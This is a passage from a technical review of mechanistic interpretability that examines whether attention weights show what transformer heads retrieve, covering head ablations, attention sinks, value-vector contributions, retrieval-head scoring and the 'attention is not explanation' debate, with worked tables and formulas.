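The previous experiments removed a head's contribution, which includes both where it attends and what it passes on. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, separated the two. They studied hybrids in which a few softmax layers handle long-range recall and linear attention does the rest. Fine-tuning these models on worked solutions to mathematics problems improved their reasoning but often made them worse at needle-in-a-haystack retrieval. The researchers then restored some of the softmax layers' weights to their values before fine-tuning, without further training.

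If the fine-tuned model had lost its ability to attend to the right place, restoring the query and key matrices should help, but restoring the value matrix should not. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a two-billion-parameter model on two 128,000-token needle tests and on MATH500, a set of math problems.

| Version | Needle test 2 | Needle test 3 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88.0 | 30.4 | 4.7 |
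| After fine-tuning | 48.4 | 7.6 | 34.4 |
| Queries and keys restored | 83.2 | 30.8 | 33.7 |
| Queries only | 79.0 | 24.4 | 34.2 |
| Keys only | 71.6 | 13.2 | 34.2 |
| Values only | 36.6 | 15.2 | 32.1 |

Restoring both queries and keys recovered nearly all of the lost retrieval and kept most of the gain in mathematics. In this model, finding the needle therefore depended largely on where the softmax layers attended. Restoring the old values made retrieval worse on the second test, but this result is harder to interpret because those values may not have fitted the other weights, which had changed during fine-tuning.

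In some models, redirecting attention was not enough to restore accuracy. In a version with nine billion parameters, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the second test from 67.2 to 9.4 percent at 256,000 tokens, and restoring queries and keys raised it only to 19.6 percent. In Jet-Nemotron-2B, another hybrid, the same repair lowered accuracy from 11.6 to 7.6 percent at that length. Other parts of these models must also have contributed to the loss.

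Zhou and colleagues also used attention maps to show that fine-tuning makes attention more local. For each head they computed the mean attention distance,

$$\bar d_h = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\sum_{j \le i}(i-j)\,a_{ij}\Big]$$

which weights the distance to each token by the attention it gets. In the most affected layer of a five-billion-parameter model, this distance fell in 25 of 32 heads, measured on a prompt of 8,192 tokens. But the fine-tuned model still found between 97 and 100 percent of needles at 32,000 tokens, about as many as before. Most of the heads in a layer can therefore become more local by this measure without any visible loss of retrieval.

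Mean attention distance also counts attention to the sink as long-range. At the end of an 8,192-token text, moving a tenth of a head's attention from the first token to the most recent ones lowers the mean distance by about 800 tokens. A weaker sink would look like a loss of long-range attention, even if the head attended to the needle exactly as before.

### Disturbing the local heads

Experiments on local heads contradict the simple reading most clearly. Liu and colleagues added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to heads in their half-NoPE hybrids, then tested the models on RULER and BABILong at 4,096 tokens, the training length. Noise in the position-biased heads did more harm than noise in the NoPE heads.

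The result is most striking in the version with 128-token windows. No windowed head can attend from the question to a needle 2,000 tokens back, yet the model depended more on the windowed heads than on the heads that could.

Liu and colleagues take this as support for their view that the position-biased heads reduce the noise (irrelevant text) that the NoPE heads bring in. The experiment shows that the position-biased heads matter, but not what they contribute.

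A simpler explanation is that noise in these heads damages general language processing. Local heads help build the representations from which later heads compute their queries, keys and values. If the vector at "York" no longer encodes that the previous word was "New", a later head may fail to match it with a question about New York. The model would then do badly on many short tasks as well as on a long-context task.

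Experimenters could separate these explanations by putting the answer right next to the question and adding the same noise. If accuracy fell just as much, the damage would have little to do with distance. Without such a comparison, the general explanation is at least as plausible as noise reduction. Under both explanations, a layer can be essential for a long-context task without attending to the distant evidence.

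Ablating a head by zeroing it removes its information, while adding noise hides that information and also sends a false signal to later layers. Those layers might be more sensitive to false signals from one group of heads than from the other, even if they used equal amounts of information from both.

Another way to test for local processing leaves the heads alone and shortens the text. The experimenter runs the model on the full text and again on only the last few tokens, then compares the residual stream at the final token, layer by layer:

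$$c_\ell = \cos\big(x_\ell^{\text{full}} - \mu_\ell,\ x_\ell^{\text{short}} - \mu_\ell\big)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $\mu_\ell$ is the average vector over all tokens. Subtracting $\mu_\ell$ removes a shared component that would make any two vectors look alike. If the early layers used only nearby words, $c_\ell$ would stay close to 1 in those layers and fall later. In practice the vectors usually change least in the early layers, but they do change there, which suggests that these layers specialise in nearby words only partly, if at all.

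How steeply similarity falls at each layer matters more than how low it is, because the residual stream is a running total. A difference that enters at layer 2 is still there at layer 20, so low similarity in a late layer doesn't mean that this layer used distant text. If similarity falls most steeply in the first few layers, much of the distant information may be entering there, even though the lower similarity in later layers seems to suggest that it enters late.

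Shortening the text can also move the sink to a different token, which changes the vectors for reasons unrelated to missing information. Keeping the opening marker in both versions reduces this problem, but a full stop that was a second sink in the long text may still behave differently in the short one.

### When an ablation can mislead

Interventions also need checks of their own. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing piece of ablation code and found that it didn't disable the heads it was supposed to. In the smallest GPT-2, each layer combines the outputs of its twelve heads as

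$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{12} o^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

where the matrix $W_O^{(h)}$ spreads each head's 64 numbers over all 768 coordinates of the residual stream. To remove a head, the code must set $o^{(h)}$ to zero before this step. The audited code instead set 64 coordinates of $y$ to zero, which removed a slice of every head's contribution and left the rest of the chosen head in place.

Huang compared the two versions on a simple copying task, in which the model reads four words and then has to complete a repetition of them. The two versions' estimates of each head's importance had a correlation of only 0.06, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The mistake could not have been detected from the faulty version's results alone.

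Accuracy can also hide a real effect. GPT-2 got 99.5 percent of the copying examples right, but the average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83, or a probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered this log-probability by 0.41 on average, cutting the probability by about a third. The correct word can still rank first after such a cut, leaving accuracy unchanged. On an arithmetic task, the model got every example wrong, so accuracy couldn't fall any further.

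Some of the experiments above have these problems. *Garbage Attention* zeroed each head's part of the output matrix, which removes the right component, but the model might have lost confidence with little change in its MMLU accuracy. Several of Li and colleagues' scores fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the heads mattered. But disabling two different sets of heads could do different amounts of damage even if accuracy falls to zero both times.

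Huang chose the five heads using half the examples and tested them on the other half. Random groups of five heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.03 per head, and random groups from the same layers by 0.05, so the effect of the chosen heads wasn't due to lucky selection. But the chosen heads also lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers, by about two thirds as much as in copying. Four of the five were in the first two layers, where damage is likely to affect many tasks. The extra effect on copying was not statistically reliable, and it shrank in a larger repeat of the experiment.

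If two heads carry the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model fails when both are removed. Tests that remove one head at a time can therefore make a retrieval head look idle. Disabling heads in groups, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and Li and colleagues did, reduces this risk, but larger groups also cause more general damage. When Li and colleagues disabled the top 10 percent of heads instead of the top 5 percent, the model more often repeated the same phrase until it reached the length limit.

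Setting an output to zero can also give later layers an input they never received in training. Huang suggests replacing the output with its average, or with its output on another text, to check whether the effect depends on using zero. The problem is smallest for a head that produces almost nothing, since zeroing it hardly changes the residual stream. For a head with a large output, a drop in performance may reflect both the missing information and the unfamiliar input.

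## What attention weights leave out

Attention weights don't show what a head adds to the residual stream, because two heads with identical attention maps can add different things if their value vectors differ. Ablating a head can show that the model depends on it, but not what the head added.

### The length of the value vectors

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other 0.1 to a needle whose value vector has length 5.

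| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product | Share of the two products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Needle | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 | 85% |

The sink gets nine times as much attention as the needle, but the needle adds more than five times as much to the output as the sink does. Anyone sorting heads by attention mass would wrongly classify this head as idle.

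In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the product of each attention weight and its value vector instead of the weight alone. They first passed each value vector through the head's output matrix, so that its length reflects what reaches the residual stream. They applied this to BERT, using the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study. The lengths of the transformed value vectors typically varied by about 22 percent around a head's average, but in the most uneven head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

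The correction made the biggest difference for the separator, BERT's main sink. Its large weights were paired with short vectors (the rank correlation was −0.69), so its contribution was small. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. This supports Clark and colleagues' guess that attention to the separator is a no-op. BERT also discounted common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than lower weights. A word's rarity correlated at 0.75 with the length of its vector, but at only 0.06 with the attention it received.

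Length alone can still mislead, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how much of the output each token accounts for in the direction the output actually takes:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, a_{ij} v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

Here $v_j$ and $o_i$ are the value vector and the output after the output matrix. The contributions sum to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. If the sink's value vector in the example pointed in the opposite direction to the needle's, the output would have length 0.41, and the contributions would be 1.22 for the needle and −0.22 for the sink.

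They then asked how much of the variation in this measure each factor explains in Llama-3.1-8B. A value of 1 in the table would mean that the factor explains all of the variation.

| Factors multiplied together | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Weight and length | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Weight and direction | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Length and direction | 0.73 | 0.02 |

Across all tokens, the attention weight explains less than 6 percent of the variation in the contribution weight. These numbers measure how much the two differ but don't establish which is better. Stronger evidence comes from a test on four models, in which Cunningham and Muça Cirone erased the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much prediction worsened. Contribution weights identified the important and unimportant tokens best at every removal rate,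 and raw attention weights did worst. The texts had at most 512 tokens, so the size of the advantage in long contexts is unknown.

The table also contains the best evidence in defence of attention maps, because the weight is by far the most informative single factor once the first token is excluded. An attention map without its sinks is a rough guide to what a head takes in, which is a good reason to exclude them as Oskin did. But the removal test also excluded sinks, and raw weights still came last, so excluding sinks doesn't fully correct the map.

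### Whether the first token carries anything

The sink's value vector is short, but it can still contribute to the head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that it is typically between 5 and 30 percent as long as the other value vectors in the same head. If it is 20 percent as long and gets 0.9 of the attention, its contribution has a length of 0.18, in units of an ordinary value vector, while all the other tokens together can add at most 0.1. The sink could easily supply most of the head's small output.

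Experiments seem to disagree on whether the first token's value vector matters. Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank it in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, and prediction error rose steadily. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) set it to zero in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention, and concluded that it carries no useful information in those heads.

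Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector can't contain anything from the rest of the text. In a model that puts the same marker at the start of every input, the vector is identical every time. It can still affect the output, as a constant does in an equation, and a model trained with it may do worse without it. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* likewise describes the sink's value as a shared bias added to the outputs of all tokens. Rizwan and colleagues describe two interpretations of the sink. One of them, that the model stores information there for later use, can't be right for a fixed opening marker.

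Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the constant partly offsets a drift in the attention output. Ordinary tokens' value vectors point slightly towards one another, so many tiny attention weights on them would add up to a drift in their common direction. The sink's value vector points slightly away from theirs, with an average cosine of about −0.2, so it would subtract some of that drift. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the rise in prediction error.

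Another part of their evidence is weaker. They found that a head's output is shortest when the sink holds somewhat less than all the attention, and they take this as a sign that the sink opposes the other tokens. But in their own geometric model, a sink vector perpendicular to the others produces the same effect. If the sink vector is a fifth as long as the rest, the output is shortest at a sink share of 0.96 when the sink is perpendicular, and only slightly lower, at 0.93, when it opposes the others with a cosine of −0.2.

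### Later sinks that mark groups of tokens

Unlike a sink at the first token, a sink in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, argue that such sinks "catch, tag and release" tokens. (This is not the Zhang team that used attention to select sentences.) A group of tokens attends to the sink, the sink's value vector adds the same mark to all of them, and a later layer uses the mark to find them again.

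They prove that a two-layer network can use this mechanism to average the numbers that follow a separator. Each token starts as a pair, its number followed by a tag. The table shows an example with the sequence 3, 8, separator, 2, 4, where the separator's tag is −100.

| Token | At the start | After layer 1 | Weight from the last token in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| 8 | (8, −1) | (8, 0) | 0 |
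| Separator | (0, −100) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 99) | 0.5 |

In layer 1, the tokens 2 and 4 give almost all their attention to the separator, whose value vector adds 100 to their tags. In layer 2, the last token attends evenly to the tokens with large tags and outputs the average, 3.

Layer 1 determines which tokens layer 2 will average, entirely through its sink. An attention map would not show this, because layer 1 would look idle and layer 2 would look like an average over recent tokens. If we set the separator's value vector to zero in layer 1, the tags never appear. The last token then puts all its attention on the separator in layer 2, and the network outputs 0.

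The evidence from trained language models is less complete. In an early layer of Phi-3 Medium, Zhang, Khan and Papyan found a head with two sinks. The tokens formed two clusters according to which sink they attended to, and similar clusters were visible in the residual stream at layer 17. This shows that the grouping persists into later layers, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

To test its use, they compared three ways of compressing the model to half its size, only one of which preserves the simple matrix structure that produces sinks. All three scored about the same on MMLU without worked examples, but the method that preserves sinks gained more from each added example. This fits the idea that tags help a model keep its examples apart. However, the methods differ in many other ways, and compression changes the whole network.

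The final version of *Attention Sinks* adds that a simple classifier can recover information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true, but a classifier can find information that the model does not use.

This account is more compatible with the no-op view than it seems. Zhang and colleagues think the no-op view is probably right about the first token and apply their own account only to sinks that depend on the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* also finds that later sinks differ from the first-token sink in 11 model families. The later sinks it studies arise mostly in middle layers, last for a varying number of layers, and draw less attention than the first token.

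Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, offer a way to tell them apart. They call a sink "broadcast" if it adds the same substantial vector to many tokens. If a head gives a sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention and its output has a length of at most $\delta$, then the sink's value vector must satisfy

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

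where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. A no-op sink must therefore have a short value vector. A broadcast sink has one of ordinary length, and because every token receives a multiple of the same vector, the head's outputs all lie close to a single line.

DINOv2-G, a large vision model, had both kinds of sink. Sinks in early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, and sinks in deeper layers mostly fitted the broadcast pattern. The results of interventions were consistent with these labels. Zeroing a no-op sink's value changed little, while removing a broadcast sink's contribution had an effect. Giving a no-op sink an ordinary token's value was disruptive.

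Every token in such a model can attend to every other, so even the first token can collect information. The proportions may therefore not carry over to language models, but the test itself should. It would be most useful for the first full stop, which is a second sink in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. If the full stop's value vector is of ordinary length and varies with the text, a head that attends to it from several pages later may be retrieving something about the opening sentence.

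Fesser and colleagues found that adding a gate removed the no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks. A gate gives a head another way to do nothing, but it doesn't replace broadcast sinks, which the head uses to share information.

### Recent positions that hold distant information

A head that attends three tokens back may be collecting a fact from page 3, if a lower layer has already moved it there.

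For example, a text might contain "The gate code is 7319", followed by 5,000 irrelevant tokens and then "What is the gate code? It is". We assume that one coordinate of the residual stream represents "7319", that it is 1 at the position of the number and 0 everywhere else, and that heads pass it on unchanged.

| Layer | Reading position | Attends mainly to | Weight | "7319" coordinate afterwards |
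|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | "code" in the question | "7319", 5,000 tokens back | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Lower | Final "is" | Neighbouring words | – | 0 |
| Upper | Final "is" | "code", three tokens back | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The model can now answer because the final position contains a strong trace of the number. But when an experimenter measures attention from that position, both layers have a needle mass of zero and look local. The lower layer read the distant number from a different position, and the upper layer completed the retrieval with a local read.

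Small trained networks learn to divide work between layers in a similar way. Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer network to pick out one token and add a transformed copy of it to every other token. In the solution they show, the first layer attends to the chosen token. In the second layer, each token attends mainly to itself, and its vector already includes the copy. Larger models probably do some of this too. Oskin found that a model uses the passage that is present when it processes the key word of the question, which is what we would expect if that word's position collects the answer.

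The obvious remedy is to measure attention from more positions. In a model with full attention, a fact that moves across the context in a single step must appear as distant attention from some position. In the example, averaging over the eight tokens of the question and the start of the answer would give the lower layer a needle mass of 0.11. Yang and colleagues averaged over the question and answer, so their measurements would have detected such a read.

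Performance fell when Li and colleagues blocked attention from the question and answer to the evidence. If the tokens between the evidence and the question had already carried the fact forward, the blocking should have mattered less. So the relay in their models seems to start mostly at the question.

Neither point helps with the upper layer, which attends locally from every position. Averaging its attention weights over positions can't show that the information it collected came from far away. The same is true of sliding-window layers that pass information forward in short steps.

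### What a head writes towards the answer

A head can also attend to the right place and write something irrelevant. The copying score that Wu and colleagues use to find retrieval heads avoids this problem only when the answer is a word in the needle. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) studies questions that share no words with the needle, so the model has to work out the connection. In the paper's illustration, a head must attend to "Eiffel Tower" and produce the name "Yuki". One head gives the phrase 0.30 of its attention but adds nothing to the score of "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 and raises that score by 1.3.

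Their method, LOCOS, measures this directly. A language model scores each possible next token $y$ by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a learned vector $u_y$. The direct contribution of token $j$ to the correct answer, through a given head, is therefore

$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot \big(a_{j}\, W_O v_j\big)$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. For a needle of $m$ tokens in a text of $n$, the head's score is the average, over the tokens of correct answers, of

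$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{m}{n-m}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

The subtraction removes contributions that a head makes wherever it attends, such as a general preference for common words.

Gema and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads in six models by replacing each head's query with its average query, so that the head could no longer direct its attention based on the question. They tested the models on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, measured as the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. The intact model scores 0.401.

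| How the researchers chose the heads | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the answer (LOCOS) | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying score from ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score from the same non-literal tests | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The copying score therefore misses most of the heads that matter here.

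The two methods also differ in how they combine measurements, so that comparison doesn't show that relying on attention weights made the copying score worse. Gema and colleagues therefore built an attention-only version of their own score, with $a_j$ in place of $\phi_j$ and everything else unchanged. Disabling the top 50 heads by this version left Qwen3-8B at 0.148, compared with 0.337 for the copying score on the same tests. That drop is more than half of the full score's improvement over the copying score, and it required no information about what the heads write.

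In three of the other six models, LOCOS found heads whose removal did more damage, and in two the two versions were about equal. Attention alone did better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling the 20 heads it selected left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Measuring a head's output seems to make the selection more dependable, but a well-designed attention measure is often nearly as good.

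This test may be circular. LOCOS chooses heads because their output raises the score of the right answer, so removing them might lower that score whether or not they retrieve anything. To address this, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as also contributing strongly to the answer, but from text outside the needle. Performance stayed close to normal.

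The reply helps but isn't conclusive, because a head that attends to the needle and pushes against the right answer also gets a negative score, and disabling such a head shouldn't make the model do worse. The results on other tasks are more convincing, because the researchers hadn't used those tasks to choose the heads. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. The model's recall of memorised facts and its simple arithmetic stayed near normal. But across six models and two long-context tests, disabling LOCOS heads did the most damage in only half of the cases. On MuSiQue, disabling the heads with high copying scores did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

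A similar method gave even less clear results in a smaller setting. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are texts designed to hijack a language model. They scored each head by combining its push towards one verdict with its share of the residual stream. For one class of inputs, removing six heads chosen by the combined score hurt the classifier more than removing six chosen by that push alone. For the other class it hurt less, and all the effects were small.

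LOCOS also counts only direct effects on the answer, so its scores would be misleading for both layers in the gate-code example. The lower layer's head writes the number at "code", not at the final position, so its contribution isn't counted. The upper layer's head writes towards the answer, but its score is negative because it takes the number from a token outside the needle. Removing the lowest-scoring heads did no harm, which suggests that such relays weren't essential in these tests, though other heads could have compensated.

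### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about how much attention weights explain before large language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on top, trained for tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. The attention weights correlated only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and the other on deleting the word. Jain and Wallace also held the rest of each network fixed and could usually find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They concluded that the original weights couldn't be the explanation of the prediction.

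Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen those alternative weights separately for each text, so a network might not be able to produce them. On some of the tasks, networks did about as well with evenly split attention, so those tasks couldn't show whether attention was informative. They then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different weights, which worked to some extent. But when they gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation, the original weights helped it more than the imitating networks' weights did. They concluded that attention weights can contain information about which words matter, even though different weights could lead to the same prediction.

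The two results are compatible, and the gaps described above help explain why. If two sinks have value vectors near zero, a head can move its attention from one to the other without changing its output. If a word's information has already spread to its neighbours, as it does in a recurrent network, a head can collect that information from any of them. In both cases, very different weights give the same prediction, but the weights the model learned may still reflect what it does.

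Neither paper tested transformers over long contexts. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) found a similar gap between weight and effect in the weights that some models assign to their own layers. In a model with attention residuals, like one that Rizwan and colleagues trained, these weights show directly which earlier layers each layer draws on. Javadov tested one such model, with 600 million parameters, on 200 questions that asked for the value paired with a given key. Javadov removed one kind of source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell.

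| Source | Weight, attention layers | Effect of removal | Weight, feed-forward layers | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks of layers | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Most recent complete block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward layers, the current block gets 60 percent of the weight, but removing the original word vectors does five times as much damage as removing that block. The most recent complete block gets almost a tenth of the weight in both the attention and feed-forward layers, but removing it does little damage.

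Javadov also loaded an ordinary model into the same software, which assigned it weights by a fixed formula. The model showed a strong recency bias, with 84 percent of the weight on the current block, although it had never learned how to weight layers.

These weights are across depth rather than across tokens, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about sinks. It also used a single small model, which answered only 54 percent of four-choice questions correctly. But it clearly shows that even when the weights are learned in training, the average weight can rank the sources in the wrong order.

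### Making an attention profile informative

Some useful additions require almost no extra computation, since the model already computes the necessary vectors. Researchers could report each segment's contribution next to its attention mass, and give separate figures for the question and the answer instead of a single average. They could also subtract the mass that the needle receives when the question is meaningless, as Li and colleagues did. If the needle's contribution in a layer is large, appears at the question and disappears when the question is meaningless, that layer is very likely matching content.

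To find out what information attention carries, an experimenter has to intervene on the model. The most direct intervention keeps every attention weight in a layer fixed and replaces some of the value vectors. In the gate-code example, the experimenter could prepare a second text with the code 2846 and run three tests on each layer.

| Replacement, with attention weights unchanged | Result to look for | What it would indicate |
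|---|---|---|
| The needle's value vectors, taken from the second text | The answer becomes 2846 | The layer carries the fact from the needle |
| The recent tokens' value vectors, taken from the second text | The answer becomes 2846 | The layer completes a retrieval through nearby tokens |
| The sink's value vector, replaced by its average over many texts | The answer gets worse | The sink carries something specific to this text |

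The second test would reveal the upper layer, which no attention measure can do. The third test would distinguish a tag from a constant, because a constant equals its own average. The first two tests also avoid the unfamiliar inputs that zeroing can create.

As with ablations, the experimenter should also record how much probability shifts from 7319 to 2846, and repeat the tests on groups of layers in case several layers carry the code.
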